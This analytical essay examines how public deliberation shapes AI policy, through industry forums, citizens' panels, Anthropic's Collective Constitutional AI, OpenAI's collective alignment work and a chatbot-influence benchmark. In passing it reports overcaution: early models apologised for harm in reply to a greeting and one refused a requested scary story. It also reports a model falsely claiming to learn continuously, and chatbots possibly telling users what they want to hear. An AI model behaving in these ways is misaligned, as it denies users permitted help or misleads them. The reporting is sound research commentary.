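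In November 2025, Meta sponsored a forum with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that 503 people from India and the United States took part. They considered how people should use AI agents and where users "see the most value" in them. The second question invites a list of good uses and leaves no obvious place to raise harm to anyone other than the user.

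Participants were still willing to reject some uses. They supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were wary of them for complex medical or financial ones. They became more open to letting agents act alone if users had privacy protection and controls such as final approval. People in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking users directly instead of guessing from their location or language.

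Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the event in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, saying it would deal with decisions that involve difficult trade-offs and have no simple answers. One of its advisers, the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, listed the competing values in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* as convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight. These cover much of what matters to someone using an agent, but they leave out the person whose job the agent takes over and the question of who pays when it makes a mistake.

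### Reading the chatbot proposals closely

Chang and colleagues published the exact wording and results of the 2023 proposals, so readers can see how much the answers depended on how the organizers framed the choices.

Under three proposals, a chatbot should use a user's past conversations "to offer the best user experience." The first applies even if the user is not informed, the second if the user is informed, and the third if the user is informed and can also see and delete the conversations. All three have the chatbot using the conversations and mention a benefit to the user. None mentions anything else a company might do with the data or requires the user's permission. At the end, between 78% and 88% of participants in each country supported the version with deletion. Chang and colleagues conclude that people favored transparency and control over their data, which were the two things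 that varied between the proposals.

Participants could have rejected all three proposals, but few did. Only 5 to 9% opposed the version with deletion, which is good evidence that most people find it acceptable. This doesn't show that they prefer it to a chatbot that keeps no record, because people rated each proposal separately and no proposal described one.

The organizers asked participants to rate a proposal that allowed chatbots to use people's online activity for personalization with their permission and, as an alternative, one that gave priority to standard answers that use no personal data. Chang and colleagues concluded that participants did not mind chatbots relying on user data as long as users allowed it. But in Germany the average rating was 6.01 for personalization with permission and 6.17 for standard answers, and in the United States both averaged 6.78. At least 15% of the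 Germans and 35% of the Americans supported both. Nobody asked participants to choose between the two, so the ratings don't show which kind of chatbot they would prefer.

Participants also said whether chatbots should be humanlike at all, and in Germany 40% ended in favor and 45% against. Yet 58% of the same Germans supported making chatbots "as humanlike as possible" if the user is informed. So at least 18% backed this proposal without favoring humanlike chatbots in general. They may have objected only to deception, in which case telling the user solves the problem. Or they may have agreed with the safeguard and accepted the rest of the proposal along with it. A separate proposal that only required companies to tell users how humanlike a chatbot is would have helped distinguish these explanations.

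Two proposals about freedom give the clearest sign that wording still mattered. One would let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". The other would let users, informed or not, interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law. The second also allows a lawful romance, with less protection for the user, so people who support it should also support the first. But the second was more popular in every country. In Brazil, 64% supported it at the end, compared with 38% for the first. The mention of romance probably explains most of the difference.

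This table shows how much higher the average rating was for the proposal that didn't mention romance.

| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Control group before | Control group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| Germany | 2.15 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| Spain | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| United States | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.89 |

The gap shrank by about half among German and American participants, much more than in their control groups, who only answered the survey twice. In Brazil and Spain, it shrank less than in the control groups. The gap is an imperfect measure of framing because the two proposals aren't equivalent. Someone could oppose the first because it doesn't say that use must be lawful. Still, the gap didn't disappear in any country, even though participants had discussed both proposals before giving their final answers.

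### The remedy that kept coming back

Of the 36 proposals that Chang and colleagues compared with the control group, 15 concern whether someone has been informed, knows that AI is involved or has given permission. None of the 36 mentions a regulator, compensation for people a chatbot harms, or a public or nonprofit alternative to a company's product.

Tech Policy Press sums up the 2023 and 2024 forums by saying that people are open to many uses of chatbots "as long as they're properly informed". That is a fair summary of the answers, but one would expect those answers because so many of the proposals participants rated differed in whether the user is informed. The forums can show that participants prefer an informed user to an uninformed one, but not that they would choose information over compensation or a public regulator.

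Support for having a chatbot identify itself in every response, however, fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain, where the most common shift was toward periodic reminders. Participants seem to have considered how tiresome constant warnings would be. The drop counts against the idea that they simply absorbed a preference for transparency from the briefing.

The industry-wide forum emphasized final approval by the user. Asking only about user controls, and not about remedies such as company liability, makes the user's vigilance look like the natural solution. Suppose an agent is about to book a flight for the wrong day. If the user has to approve the booking, she may catch the mistake, but if she misses it, the company can point out that she approved it. A liability rule would make the company pay for the error, giving it a reason to build an agent that makes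 fewer mistakes. People might want both, or might accept more autonomous agents if companies paid for mistakes.

### Panels that wrote their own conclusions

The Belgian government asked its citizens' panel to develop a vision for AI in the EU, a broader task than the company forums had. Agence Europe (2024) reported that the organizers sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people at random. The panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union. According to the Belgian Presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* (2024), the members heard from academics and business people, then drafted and approved the text themselves.

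Their nine messages include many ideas that a list of chatbot features would leave out. Members wrote that a few companies' monopoly over AI could endanger democracy. They suggested that a robot tax could help pay for retraining, and that artists whose work AI draws on should receive compensation. They asked how governments would fund social security if people did fewer jobs, and whether the current economic model was still viable. They recommended a right of access to AI for everyone in the EU.

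The sponsor's concerns also appear in the text. The presidency wanted digital technology to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and independence. The members warned that Europe was at a competitive disadvantage in AI and called on the EU to make sure it earned enough from the technology. They may have already held these views, or the speakers may have convinced them. The task and the experts can still influence people who write their own conclusions.

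No one seriously proposed doing without the technology, either. In a poem that the panel put in its introduction, one member wrote of a world without AI as already gone. That may reflect the organizers' premise or just a realistic view of 2024.

Parts of the panel's final text would be hard for a government to act on. In the section on the economy, the panel asks where several hundred billion euros of investment would come from and raises different forms of taxation as questions, without choosing among them. FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian ministry that organized the panel, said the messages should inspire the next European Commission's agenda for 2024–2029 and could help Belgium decide its own positions. The panel approved the text almost unanimously, with three minor comments, but it is easier to agree on questions about taxation than on a specific tax rate.

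The panel also reported, in its press release *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the content of the EU's AI Act. A narrower remit might have hidden this mismatch, because people rating proposals taken from the Act would have found it much harder to point out.

In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, consulted 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups, on the proposals in Colorado's AI act. The act regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI. Participants could discuss what the law should demand of an AI system's makers and users, but they did not choose the options. This time legislators, rather than companies, had picked them when writing the act.

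In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, worked with the University of Geneva to convene an assembly of 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland. The center's report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (February 2026), combines the assembly's 20 proposals with a survey of 734 residents. In *AI, good servant, bad master*, the center describes the proposals as ways to regulate and support the deployment of AI. That description covers both restrictions and encouragement, but it assumes that AI will be deployed. The center also found that people already used AI heavily despite serious worries about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy, so how to manage deployment may have seemed the only practical question.

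Panels without a powerful sponsor have to find an audience for their conclusions. After the UK People's Panel on AI in 2023, two of its members spoke at a digital ethics summit held by techUK, an industry body. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) also describes a policy brief on lessons from the panel and a combined report on the AI Fringe that includes the panel's insights. Members who speak for themselves can challenge how officials and companies define the issue. But nobody in the audience has to respond to the panel's conclusions, whereas a company that commissions a forum has at least asked for its findings.

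### How well the organizers' defense holds up

Organizers of the company forums can cite several safeguards. An advisory committee vetted the 2023 briefing, the control groups show which changes would have happened anyway, and the published tables let outsiders check the conclusions. The tables were especially valuable because critics could not have found the wording effects above if Meta and Stanford had released only a summary. The organizers of the UK juries also published their scenarios, witness instructions and slides.

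The advisory committee is a weaker protection against a frame its members share. It checked the briefing and also provided many of the experts who answered participants' questions. If its members all saw chatbot policy as a matter of informing users, that assumption could have shaped both the briefing and the experts' answers. Close reading of the kind Barisione recommends would be a better check than relying on the same people in both roles.

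There is also a good argument for consulting the public at all. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, bases such forums on the principle that people affected by a policy have a right to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. Without the forums, companies would settle many of these questions privately. A narrow consultation that a company publishes may well be better than none, provided that nobody mistakes it for a broader one. Chang and colleagues come close to encouraging that mistake when they describe the issues as the beginnings of a "social contract" between people and chatbots, since such a contract would presumably also cover what companies owe people when things go wrong.

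The most practical defense for leaving out some options is that companies need answers they can use. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) announced the industry-wide results by presenting the forum as a way for AI companies to develop products that respond to public opinion. That is a fair reason not to ask about public ownership, which no company can introduce by itself, but it doesn't justify leaving out the other missing options, because a company can decide not to build a feature or promise to compensate users for its agents' mistakes.

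Participants in the 2023 forum had the option of rejecting chatbot romance altogether. Between 73% and 78% of them in each country ended the weekend supporting a proposal to train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship and rule out romance, making it one of the most popular proposals. If the organizers had offered only romance with the user informed or uninformed, they might have reported that people wanted transparency about chatbot romance.

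Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, says more companies are joining a second industry-wide forum in 2026, which will cover a wider range of subjects. Its organizers could add proposals to withhold a feature or make companies liable, and ask participants to rank them against user controls. They could also show the new proposals to only a random half of the participants and compare how the two halves rate the proposals both saw. With 503 participants, as in 2025, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±9 percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether support for a control such as final approval depends heavily on the lack of alternatives.

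## How public input becomes rules for AI systems

Public opinion can affect how a chatbot behaves only after a developer turns it into something usable for training. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this and described the steps in detail. At most of those steps, the company or its partners made choices that participants never saw.

### Voting on rules for a chatbot

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed a training method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, called a constitution. For each prompt in a database, a grader model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits one of the principles. The company uses these choices to train a preference model, which rewards the chatbot for responses like the ones picked. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily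 than the opaque choices of crowdworkers that an older method relies on.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public supply the principles, a process described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to have recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because people in unfiltered pilots had submitted nonsense. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But probably far fewer had both read about generative AI and discussed it, so the sample likely overrepresents people interested in AI.

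Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 votes each. They received no briefing and could not reply to one another. The process was closer to a survey that lets respondents add questions, though Anthropic called it online deliberation. Nobody had to give a reason or answer an objection, so there was little to weaken the frames people arrived with. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate could produce a more reflective result.

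### The organizers' seed statements

Participants read in the instructions that the rules came from "people like you", but the organizers had written the first 21, known as seed statements, as examples of suitable statements. Anthropic's existing constitution had inspired seven of them.

Huang and colleagues think the seed statements made little difference to the result, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. The voting gives this some support, since the seeds did no better than the other statements. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) reappear almost word for word in the public constitution, some merged with participants' statements, and a little under half of all statements scored high enough to be included.

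However, the seed statements could also have influenced what participants wrote. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. The first contributors therefore had to vote on every seed before writing anything, and later participants read what those contributors had written. The seeds were meant to have some such influence, because participants in pilots without seeds had often proposed rules that were out of scope. All 21 seeds describe how the AI should act, and none deals with who should control it or who should pay for the harm it causes.

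The seeds also complicate the comparison between the two constitutions. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports an overlap of roughly 50% between the public's 75 principles and the company's 58. The company's constitution had inspired five of the nine recurring seeds, so the overlap may not mean that the public reached many of the same conclusions independently. The table follows three of those five seeds.

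| Anthropic's constitution | Seed statement | Public constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Least threatening or aggressive | Should not be threatening or aggressive | Least threatening or aggressive |
| Most opposed to torture, slavery and cruelty | Should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Least endorses torture, slavery or cruelty |
| Less of a threat to humanity | Should not act in a way that might threaten humanity | Less likely to threaten or eradicate humanity |

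Anthropic's announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives a principle about human rights as an example of similarity, but that principle was a seed statement written by the organizers. The organizers also wrote the two "conflicting public statements", one favoring the common good and the other individual liberty, that the announcement uses to illustrate conflict among participants.

People did vote on these statements, so it is fair to say the public approved of the principles that passed. But agreeing with a rule someone else wrote is weaker evidence of what people care about than proposing one. The emphasis on accessibility for people with disabilities is more convincing as a public contribution because no seed statement mentioned it.

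### From votes to principles

The Collective Intelligence Project's moderators removed about three-quarters of the submitted statements. Many were duplicates or nonsense. Others weren't about how a chatbot should answer. For example, one participant wanted to keep AI from people with a criminal record and set it up in a way that limits illegal use. Leaving this out made sense, since Constitutional AI can only train a model to prefer some responses to others, but the process had nowhere else to record a view about who should have access to AI.

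An algorithm then divided participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and the organizers scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

The organizers kept the statements with the highest group-aware consensus (GAC) scores until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose that number because Anthropic's own constitution had 95, and they thought training was more likely to succeed with a list of similar length. The resulting cut-off was .723, which a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in both groups (.85 × .85), or with full agreement in one and about 72% in the other.

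*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this objection, because the larger group can't pass a statement that most of the smaller one rejects. But it doesn't protect a minority whose members are spread across both groups. If a rule is bad for 5% of each group and everyone else supports it, it scores .95 × .95, or about .90, and passes easily.

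The score also favors statements too vague to oppose, such as the public constitution's instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". Neither the statement favoring the common good nor the one favoring liberty passed, so the constitution doesn't reflect that disagreement. Huang and colleagues found that the larger side led by 75 percentage points on the median statement. Their suggestion that public participation could transcend partisan divides is too optimistic, since people who agree that a chatbot should be fair may have different ideas of fairness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

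A vague principle also gives the developer's grader more discretion, because the grader has to decide which qualities are good. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles produced relatively harmless assistants, but specific principles worked better for controlling finer details of behavior.

Next, the organizers merged similar statements by hand so that an idea wouldn't get extra weight just because several people had submitted it independently. Anthropic admits that keeping the duplicates might have better preserved majority opinion. The company's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, which emphasizes that value through repetition in a way the public constitution can't.

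Merging participants' statements sometimes changed who a rule applied to. One participant wrote that AI should only be "used as a tool for good", which is a rule for the people using it. The organizers combined this with two other statements into a rule that the AI should be oriented toward the good and contribute to the good of humans.

Finally, the organizers rewrote each statement as an instruction to the grader. They tried to change as little as possible, but the training method required a comparison, so "AI should never control humans" became part of a principle telling the grader to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". This replaced an absolute limit on what AI may do with a ranking of two pieces of text, in which the grader chooses one even if both are bad.

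### What the public constitution changed

Anthropic trained two research models that differed only in their constitutions. The rest of the training reflected the developer's priorities. Both models used the same prompts, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. Early versions were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for being harmful. Anthropic fixed this by giving harmlessness data less weight relative to helpfulness data. The public had no say in this weighting, which determines how strongly principles about harmlessness influence the model.

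| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics test (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows are Elo ratings, which turn people's choices between pairs of responses into a score. The 22-point difference in harmlessness is small, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call it barely significant, while Anthropic's announcement reported no significant differences.

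The clearest benefit was on a test of social bias, where the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability. The emphasis on accessibility may explain part of this result. It may also be that the test uses questions without enough context to answer them, and the public constitution favors asking for clarification and avoiding claims without high confidence. The principle about confidence came from a seed statement.

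The public model's answers to survey questions were slightly less similar to Americans' answers than the standard model's were, across all political leanings. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model refusing more often to give an opinion. That isn't necessarily a failure, because people may prefer an impartial chatbot to one that shares their views.

Individual responses show what can go wrong when a model applies the public's principles. One principle favors the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the standard model wrote one. Whoever proposed the principle may have wanted a chatbot that doesn't frighten people, without meaning to rule out ghost stories. Another principle favors responses that indicate learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn, the public model answered that it learns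 and improves continuously, while the standard model answered, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had investigated how closely a model follows a specific principle. The bias results are good evidence that changing the constitution can change a model, but not that the model does what the participants wanted. Neither model replaced Claude, which still relied on a constitution curated by Anthropic's employees at the time of the announcement. Anthropic and its partner released the participants' votes and statements, which lets outsiders check the organizers' choices.

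### How OpenAI used people's rankings

OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes the company's decision in 2023 to fund outside experiments with "innovative democratic processes" for governing AI behavior. OpenAI later collected public input for its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports pilot studies with around 1,000 people, whose early results informed some changes to the document.

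A larger exercise followed in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and generated four responses to each, three of them meant to cover different realistic opinions. Participants ranked the responses, explained their rankings, and scored criteria OpenAI had written in advance.

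Concrete examples avoid one weakness of Anthropic's process, in which people could agree on a vague principle while imagining different responses. OpenAI's participants could also write their own criteria, which let them raise considerations that OpenAI had missed. But they could rank only the responses they were shown, and OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the document. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

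The 80% agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean that people agree with the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that it had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the document. Its rankings might therefore have matched people's fairly often whatever the document said. OpenAI could check by having the model rank the responses without the Model Spec, or with a version that contradicts it on political content. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence that people agree with the Model Spec.

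OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a chatbot to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI never asked participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

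The company then reviewed the proposals internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted a clarification about political content for a broad audience. It did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular groups. OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, where participants agree with the document's intended policy, from changes of principle, where they disagree with it. In these examples, the public helped the company express its existing policy but did not change it.

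OpenAI had serious reasons for caution. A person judging one tailored political message may see nothing wrong with it, but a company has to consider the risk of mass manipulation from millions of them. OpenAI explains that participants judged examples in isolation, without weighing such risks, but it designed the exercise that way. It could have told participants about the risks and asked them again, as a citizens' jury would hear a witness. Instead it rejected the proposals because participants hadn't considered the risks, so we don't know what they would have said if they had.

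OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. Any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. This keeps responsibility with people who can be held to account for the product, but the public's role remains advisory.

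### Deliberative polls as a standard for chatbots

Public deliberation can also help evaluate AI systems already in use. DeliberationBench measures chatbots' influence against opinion shifts from four deliberative polls.

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six chatbots and one of 12 policy topics. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, talked to the chatbot for about ten minutes on average, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest served as a control group and discussed travel. For each of the 65 proposals, the researchers compared the average shift in ratings with the shift in the original poll.

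The shifts tended to go in the same direction, both for questions on American politics (p = .02) and for questions on chatbots (p = .01). The control group showed no such pattern, so the association probably came from discussing the topics. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots' influence is broadly desirable.

The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but did not shrink significantly after conversations with chatbots. The spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose after the chatbot conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group (p = .07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear.

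The benchmark uses the shift in opinion during a poll as evidence of where good deliberation leads. If the shift partly reflects the briefing, the benchmark also reflects how the briefing framed the issue. In the hypothetical Klan rally example, a briefing about rights raised support and one about safety lowered it. A chatbot that raised support would look desirable judged by the first poll and suspect judged by the second, although its influence was the same.

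Chatbots and briefings could move people in the same direction because both give them good reasons, or because both present an issue the way experts and the press usually do. The positive association is consistent with both explanations, and if the second is right, it shows only that chatbots and briefings share a frame.

The problem is most serious for the questions about chatbots. They make up 36 of the 65 proposals and come from the forum Meta sponsored, where many options differed mainly in what the user was told. Meta also made one of the six chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues say that differences from the polls deserve particular concern if they benefit the company that makes the chatbot. Similarities should raise the same concern when that company sponsored the poll.

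Hewitt and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They concede that nobody can choose briefing material from a "view from nowhere", and that a chatbot might sometimes influence people better than a poll would. They treat agreement with the polls as initial evidence that a chatbot's influence is acceptable, recommend investigating each large difference individually, and advise developers not to train models to match the results. Their argument that people can accept the procedure without agreeing on the outcome is also persuasive, since a company's private judgment of what counts as good influence would be much harder to defend.

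This is a good defense of using the benchmark to flag possible problems. It is weaker support for the claim that the chatbots' influence is desirable, because people who accept deliberative polling in general might not accept a particular briefing. A better benchmark would use polls that had tested more than one briefing, and would score chatbots only on proposals where the choice of briefing made little difference to the results.

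The six chatbots had similar effects on opinion, so users who switch chatbots for a second opinion might get the same framing again. But the study could easily have missed moderate differences between chatbots, because only about 40 people discussed each topic with each one.

### Making the organizers' influence visible

The easiest improvement is to publish the seed statements, prompts and briefings. Anyone can trace Anthropic's seed statements into the public constitution because Huang and colleagues printed both. Organizers should also label which statements are their own during the vote, so that participants don't mistake them for other people's suggestions.

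Publishing the material shows where a frame might have entered but not how much it mattered. To measure its effect, organizers would have to vary the material. Anthropic could have randomly divided its 1,000 participants into ten separate Polis runs of 100, with one set of seed statements for five runs and another set for the other five. Runs with the same seeds would differ somewhat by chance, but much larger differences between runs with different seeds would show that the seeds influenced the result. Everyone could also vote on the same few test statements at the end. The difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points if participants' answers were independent. Choosing the two sets of seeds raises the same regress as choosing frames for a mini-public, but the experiment would still test something that Huang and colleagues could only assume.

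None of this requires the expensive step of training extra models. OpenAI could run a similar experiment by telling a random half of its participants about the risks of tailored political messages. If those participants still wanted chatbots to write such messages, the company would have a weaker case for setting their view aside.

When a result changes with the material participants see, organizers should report it as unsettled. A public constitution could list principles that passed under every set of seed statements separately from those that passed under only one, and developers could treat the second list more cautiously. OpenAI's Model Spec already separates fixed rules from defaults that users can change, and an unsettled preference about tone or humor would make a reasonable default. Letting users choose doesn't work for tailored political persuasion, because the people it targets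 aren't choosing the settings. The company has to set that rule itself, and it shouldn't present the rule as the public's choice.
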